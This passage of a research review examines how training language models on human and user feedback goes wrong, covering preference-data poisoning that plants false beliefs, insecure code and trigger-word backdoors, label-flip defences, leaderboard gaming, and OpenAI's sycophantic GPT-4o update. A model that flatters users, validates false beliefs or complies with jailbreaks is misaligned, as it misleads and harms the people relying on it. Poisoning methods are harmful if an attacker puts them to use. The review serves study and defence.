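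The researchers simulated the attacker's votes and mixed them with examples from a public dataset that stood in for other users' feedback. They then trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the attacker. One falsehood was that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. The trained model chose a false statement about the wag over a true one 51% to 65% of the time, depending on the form of the attack, compared with 5% before training. For false financial news, the figure rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so the developer would not have noticed the attack from that test.

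The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. When up to 2,000 of 5,000 examples were malicious, the model still gave its original answers about the wag and the financial news. It gave a false answer 16% of the time when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, but one person is unlikely to supply half of a company's feedback.

Insecure code was the exception. After training on the usual 200 malicious examples, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between behaviours it can already produce is easier than teaching it a new fact. They also repeated the wag experiment with direct preference optimisation. They call the effects comparable, but the reported figures are much smaller, at 11% for the forced choice and 5% for open answers.

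Feedback from honest users may not offset a single attacker's. In the test with financial news, 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false statement 73% of the time. The result depended mainly on the number of malicious examples, not their share of the data. According to the researchers, this is because the malicious votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes are mostly about other things and so don't cancel them out.

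A natural defence is therefore to limit each person's influence. If a developer used at most ten votes from each account, an attacker would need 20 accounts to supply 200. This makes an attack harder but does not stop someone who can open many accounts. The experiments do not measure how well such a limit would work.

Hillel and colleagues did not retrain any deployed product. They used GPT-5 only to check that a stronger model would also produce the false statements when prompted, which it did 43% of the time. Companies may filter users' votes in ways outsiders can't see, so the study shows a weakness in the training method but doesn't show that anyone has exploited it in a commercial system.

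In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyse mathematically how many comparisons an attacker must add to impose a chosen policy. For RLHF with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the number depends on the strength of the penalty and on how far the attacker's target is from that policy. They also conclude that direct preference optimisation tends to keep the policy closer to its starting point than RLHF does, and that this difference grows as the target gets further away. They assume an attacker who knows everything about the system and can construct any comparison, so real attackers may need more data than the theory implies.

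### Flipped labels

A malicious annotator can reverse her choices instead of adding new examples. The damage from random flips provides a baseline for judging the damage from deliberate ones. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) randomly flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of about 20,000 comparisons and trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the resulting data. They compared its answers with those of a model trained on the original labels. In the table, 50% means the two models' answers were equally good.

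| Labels flipped | Ordinary training | Correction for a known flip rate | Luo and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | – | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 55.1% |

Their method estimates a reliability w for each comparison. If p is the probability, according to the policy, that the annotator's chosen answer is really the better one, then the chance of seeing her choice is

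P(choice) = w · p + (1 − w) · (1 − p)

At w = 1 the method accepts the choice as labeled, at w = 0.5 it ignores the choice, and at w = 0 it reverses it. If the policy gives the choice a probability p of 10%, the reversed choice has a probability of 90%, so the data fit better if the label is treated as wrong. A penalty for lowering w keeps the method from discarding every choice to which the policy gives a low probability, so most comparisons keep full weight.

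The method eliminated the drop in performance caused by randomly flipped labels, but probably not just by finding those labels. It improved the model even when the researchers had flipped none. A rival method, PLC-DPO, did equally well (about 54% at every flip rate), although the labels it corrected were flipped ones no more often than chance would predict. A reward model judged the final answers, so the results don't show what people would prefer.

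An auditor could use low reliability scores to decide which labels to recheck. When researchers flipped 10% of the labels, or about 2,000, the method flagged roughly 2,600 comparisons, about 600 of which had been flipped. Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how accurately anyone can tell from a single label whether it was flipped. If people prefer the better of two answers 73% of the time, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knew the true rewards would be wrong 27% of the time, because honest annotators sometimes make the less common choice. The error rate falls to 5% for pairs on which people agree 95% of the time.

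Several judgements from the same annotator are more informative than a single one, especially on pairs with an agreed answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, which catches careless annotators but not someone who reverses the same kind of comparison every time.

Deliberate flips can do more damage than random ones because an attacker can choose which labels to reverse. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) summarises two studies. In *RankPoison*, flipped preferences led a model to write unusually long answers whenever a prompt began with a particular word, with little effect on other prompts. *PoisonBench* tested many models and found that small amounts of poisoned preference data could change their behaviour. The models often responded even to variations of the trigger that had not appeared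 in training.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) propose a defence that removes the comparisons that would do the most damage if flipped, or gives them less weight, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. A developer can identify these comparisons in advance because, in the simple kind of policy they study, flipping a comparison shifts the training signal by a fixed amount that depends on how much the two answers differ.

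The researchers flipped 30% of 160,000 training comparisons and measured how far the resulting policy was from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the comparisons with the largest potential effect, removing them cut the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. The defence helped much less when the attacker chose flips to push the policy towards a particular target. With only a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the distance was 0.130. Removing comparisons as well reduced this distance by 9.3%, while giving them lower weights reduced it by 4.9%.

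The defence also discards honest comparisons, and when the attack is small this can do more harm than the attack would have. The developer has to guess the largest number of labels an attacker could flip, and the guarantees fail if the guess is too low. Yang and colleagues describe the 30% rate as a severe test, not an estimate of how common attacks are. Most of their results come from policies far simpler than a language model.

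### Annotators who pass their work to AI

An annotator can also submit an AI tool's work as her own, usually to save time. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a program that detects AI-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. In a later study, asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the estimated rate by about half.

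These studies concern written text, which is closer to demonstrations than to comparisons. A click on "A" or "B" leaves no text to analyse, so it is harder to tell whether a person or an AI tool made the choice. If a tool made it, the tool's biases enter the data as human preferences. Suppose people pick the longer answer 55% of the time and an AI tool picks it 80% of the time. If annotators use the tool for 40% of their comparisons, the recorded preference for longer answers rises to 65%.

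Common checks on annotators could make this worse. A tool that gives the same verdict each time would do well on repeated items, and annotators who use the same tool would agree with each other unusually often. A developer who kept only the most consistent annotators might keep those who did the least work themselves. Tracking behavior such as reading time could help, though an annotator can leave a page open without reading it.

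### Models tuned to a leaderboard

Developers also have a reason to game feedback when a public ranking depends on it. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, and companies use the rankings to advertise their models. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and published only the best result. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

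Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead on the site's scale corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, which can be enough to change a model's rank.

A company can also tune a model to the voters' preferences. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had optimised for conversation reached second place. The public version later ranked far lower.

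Singh and colleagues recommend limiting the number of private versions and preventing companies from withdrawing scores. Those rules would reduce the advantage of picking the best result, but companies could still train on the votes. When Wen and colleagues trained one of their question-answering models on the votes, evaluators approved 9.4 percentage points more of its answers, though it was hardly more accurate.

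## Evidence from systems in use

People who vote on Chatbot Arena go there to judge models, but most users of a chatbot or coding assistant want to get something done, and their feedback is a by-product. Companies collect this feedback because it comes from real tasks and costs almost nothing.

### What companies record

Langfuse's *User Feedback*, a documentation page for software that monitors AI applications, lists explicit and implicit signals. Users give explicit signals by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing a star rating or writing a comment. Implicit signals include how long a user reads and whether she copies an answer, accepts a suggestion or tries again. Companies can also log follow-up messages, edits and whether people keep using the product. A tenant using AI to write to her landlord could produce any of these signals for a reason other than the obvious one.

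| Signal | Usual interpretation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The draft is good | It takes her side against the landlord |
| Follow-up message | The draft lacked what she now asks for | She has changed her mind |
| Retry | The draft is bad | She wants several to choose from |
| Copying | She will send the draft | She is pasting it into another assistant to fix it |
| Edit | The draft was wrong at that point | She is adding a fact the assistant could not know |
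| Continued use | She is satisfied | She no longer trusts herself to write without it |

### Who rates answers

Very few users press the feedback buttons. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of users willing to give explicit feedback at 1–3%, a figure taken from a guide that Tuomas Lounamaa published in May 2024 on the blog of Nebuly, a software vendor. Miguelañez's *Feedback Collection UX*, a post on another vendor's blog, gives the same range, but as a share of interactions rather than users. These can differ widely. If 2% of users ever rate anything, and those users rate one answer in 20, only 0.1% of answers receive a rating. The range is therefore best treated as an industry rule of thumb.

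The low share matters mainly because the people who rate don't seem to be a random sample. Wang and colleagues say they often hold extreme opinions, and Langfuse says unhappy users are more likely to respond. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, 100 delight the user, 800 satisfy and 100 annoy. If 5% of delighted users and 1% of satisfied users give a thumbs-up, and 10% of annoyed users give a thumbs-down, the company receives 13 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down. Its approval rate is 57%, although 90% of the conversations went well.

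Collecting a million conversations would give the same 57%, so the error is bias, not noise. The approval rate can also change when the model doesn't. If the company moved the buttons and annoyed users became half as likely to press them, approval would rise to 72%. To measure the bias, the company would have to survey a random sample of the users who had rated nothing.

### Feedback in follow-up messages

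Users who ignore the buttons often say what they think in their next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, and WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in exchange for their conversations. The researchers looked for praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for something the answer left out.

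Researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages later in a conversation contained feedback, most of it negative, and praise was rare. The LMSYS part of the sample probably overstates how common feedback is, because it came from conversations in which earlier researchers had already found feedback. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found feedback in about 30% of conversations.

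A company with millions of conversations needs a program to find the messages that contain feedback. Liu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini, which found only 36% of them. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback. Two people who labelled the same conversations agreed fairly well (κ = 0.70), so much of the noise in such data comes from the program rather than the users.

In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. The researchers read some of these requests and found users praising the model for complying with improper ones. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to jailbreak the model. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some of the answers that safety training is meant to prevent.

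### Training on what users say next

Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers that users had complained about, using either the original request alone or both the request and the complaint. Training on rewrites that used the complaint helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written for testing, but not on WildBench, whose tasks are longer and more complex. An earlier version of the paper, *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, adds that the usefulness of feedback depends largely on the quality of the user's first prompt.

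In one of their comparisons, the result depended heavily on whether the judge was given the complaint. In 48% of cases, a reward model comparing the two kinds of rewrite for LMSYS conversations preferred the one that used the complaint. Without the complaint in its input, the figure was 19%.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that judges of this kind hide the value of feedback. They had a large and a small model revise 1,000 answers that real users had complained about, with and without the complaint. Another model then decided whether each revision had addressed the complaint. The large model's success rate rose from 70% to 89% when it saw the complaint, and the small model's from 26% to 53%.

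The researchers then took the cases in which only the revision made with the complaint had solved the problem and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the successful one in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. In the rest, it rated the two as tied or chose the other revision.

The figures for real conversations are uncertain, because people who checked whether revisions had solved the problem agreed only weakly with the judging model's verdicts (κ = 0.24). The test also favours feedback by design, since the model judges whether a revision satisfies a complaint that only one of the two revisers had seen. A second experiment avoids both problems by inserting known errors into good answers, and people agreed well with the verdicts in that experiment (κ = 0.81). Feedback raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small model's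 from 43% to 78%. However, the model that inserted each error also wrote the feedback on it, so the simulated user's feedback was always correct.

The claim in the title is too strong. When the large model judged the small model's revisions, it picked the correct one 88% of the time for errors it could fix unaided and 72% of the time for errors it could fix only with feedback. Models tend to miss the same errors when judging as when writing, but they still detect many of them.

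Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no model on the feedback. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do so without first sorting messages into praise and complaint. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, the model answers "Yes, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted one word. The method shows the model this objection alongside the original question and recalculates how probable each word of its answer would have been. The training signal for a word is

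log(probability with the user's next message / probability without it)

If the objection lowers the probability of "water" from 30% to 3%, the signal is −2.3, and training makes that word less likely. If it raises the probability of "yes" from 60% to 90%, the signal is +0.4. The method therefore shows which part of the answer was wrong, which a thumbs-down cannot do.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 14,000 WildChat conversations. The largest improved on all five tests they report. Its score rose from 83.9 to 85.0 for following precise instructions and from 62.5 to 63.3 on a knowledge test. The smallest model's score rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on a general chat test but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The researchers also show that, under idealised assumptions, the method maximises whatever reward the user has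 in mind. It would presumably teach a model to tell users they are right if that is what they want to hear.

Wang and colleagues use complaints more simply. They pair the answer that displeased the user with a new one from the model in training, assume the new one is better, and apply direct preference optimisation. After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, where Liu and colleagues had found no benefit. But training on synthetic data, in which GPT-4 rather than a user marked the worse answer, raised the score to as much as 50.9. Most of the gain may therefore come from the training method rather than the users' complaints.

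### When users thank the system for failing

These studies train a model once or a few times on old conversations. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulates a small model that works by day and trains each night on the attempts a judge accepted. The 127 runs simulate up to a year of shopping or customer-service tasks. The users were programs, but the benchmarks record whether each task actually succeeded.

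When the model judged its own work, it improved and then got worse. Kongsilp also built separate programs to interpret users' reactions. One often misclassified polite resignation as success, and the model's performance collapsed in three of five runs. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this version, in four of five runs, the model performed close to one trained only on true successes for the first two weeks. Performance then declined, apparently because too few attempts were accepted, though most of those were still good. By day 60, the model was doing no better than when it judged its own work.

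In the customer-service tasks, customers could not see whether the agent had changed their booking or account. The program interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Better interpretation of the messages would not help, because the customers did not know the outcome.

Misreadings matter more when the system often fails. Suppose a model succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and the program accepts half of the successes and 3% of the failures. It then accepts 5 good attempts and about 2.7 bad ones, so about 35% of the training examples are failures. Across 97 of Kongsilp's shopping runs, the share of failures among accepted attempts had a strong negative correlation with final performance (−0.81).

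### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Feedback used | What the researchers did with it | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Complaints found by a program | Trained on a stronger model's rewrites | Benchmark scores |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | Complaints that would apply to any user | Revised the answer in question | Whether the problem was solved |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | All follow-up messages | Adjusted the probability of each word | Benchmark scores |
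| Wang and colleagues | Dissatisfied conversations | Trained against the old answers | Benchmark scores |
| Kongsilp | Simulated approval | Copied the accepted attempts | Whether the task succeeded |

The two studies differ most in their tasks. A user who asks for a label on the vertical axis tells the model exactly how to fix her chart, but her request may teach it very little about what the next user will want. Feedback that is excellent for repairing an answer can therefore be poor for training a model, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues' result does not contradict that of Liu and colleagues.

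Don-Yehiya and colleagues also kept only the 48% of complaints that a model judged relevant to anyone who asked the same question. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the complaint is sincere, but training on it would give everyone vegan recipes. Strict filtering can leave too few good examples, as Kongsilp's later runs suggest.

Biased judges may explain part of the poor result on WildBench, but they cannot explain the decline in Kongsilp's experiments, where the benchmark itself recorded success or failure. Those experiments used simulated users and very small models, so the rate of decline may not apply to commercial systems.

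### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of feedback in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, a model in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week at the time. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of it, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May.

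OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the first account, OpenAI already used such ratings to shape its models' behaviour, so the update probably changed how they entered the reward. Neither account gives the signal's weight.

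A small change in weights can reverse what training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points higher on users' ratings. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have 20%, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. If the split is 60% to 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. A theorem by Shapira and colleagues shows that strong optimisation can then make a slightly favoured behaviour frequent.

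Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests. The small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

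The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching the problem. They measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which partly overlapped with the feedback the model had just been trained on. Only the expert testers applied a different standard, and OpenAI gave their impressions less weight.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

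OpenAI's accounts are good evidence that the company added the thumbs signal, saw positive test results, heard the testers' doubts and released the model anyway. Its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. It also believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. The obvious test would be to train the same model without the thumbs signal and compare the two, but neither account reports doing this. The episode therefore shows that positive user ratings can accompany a serious fault, but not how much of the fault the ratings caused.

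OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an opt-in trial phase and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

### Ratings of conversations that users may regret

Anthropic has published data on how users rate conversations that could harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will distort the user's beliefs, replace her own value judgements or lead her to act against her values. Claude might do these, respectively, by confirming a user's belief that the government is watching her, declaring her partner toxic, or writing a break-up message that she sends unchanged.

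The researchers used a language model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. More than 95% of the model's classifications were within one level of a human rating, but this is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels.

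The study then applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher rate of thumbs-up than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it can't be explained merely by people rating personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

Ratings were below average when the conversation contained signs that users had been harmed by acting against their values or adopting judgements that were not their own. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then written that they instantly regretted it. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings.

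The method partly explains the drop in ratings. The researchers often identified harm by the user's expressions of regret, and someone who has just blamed Claude for a ruined relationship is unlikely to press thumbs-up. Users who regretted something but never returned to say so are missing from this group, and any approval they gave earlier remains in the company's data. Cheng and colleagues' experiments on advice about personal conflicts are stronger evidence that people rate flattering answers highly, because the experiments compared flattering answers with others.

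Asking users again later would catch some of this regret but not the false beliefs, because people who still thought they were under surveillance would presumably still be grateful.

High ratings for such conversations do not necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and used the reward model to select the best of up to 32 answers to each. The share of disempowering answers changed little as the number of answers increased, so the reward model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for them, but it did not reduce them either.

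### What outsiders can check

None of these conversation logs has a control group, so Sharma and colleagues do not know how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Each rating also applies to a whole conversation rather than a single answer. Disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations during 2025, but they could not identify the cause. Claude or its users may have changed, or better models may have left users with fewer simple failures to report, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of the ratings.

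Companies already compare versions of a model on real users in A/B tests, and they could answer many of these questions by following those users for longer and publishing the results. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published findings that reflect badly on their own products, which makes those findings more credible, but outsiders cannot tell what either company left out.

Researchers without access to company data can use public collections such as WildChat, but Anthropic notes that these contain more casual use than is typical. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies of Claude conversations, using a tool that hides individual users' data. Anthropic says that it reviewed their drafts for accuracy and asked for corrections to descriptions of the tool, but that the conclusions were the researchers' own.
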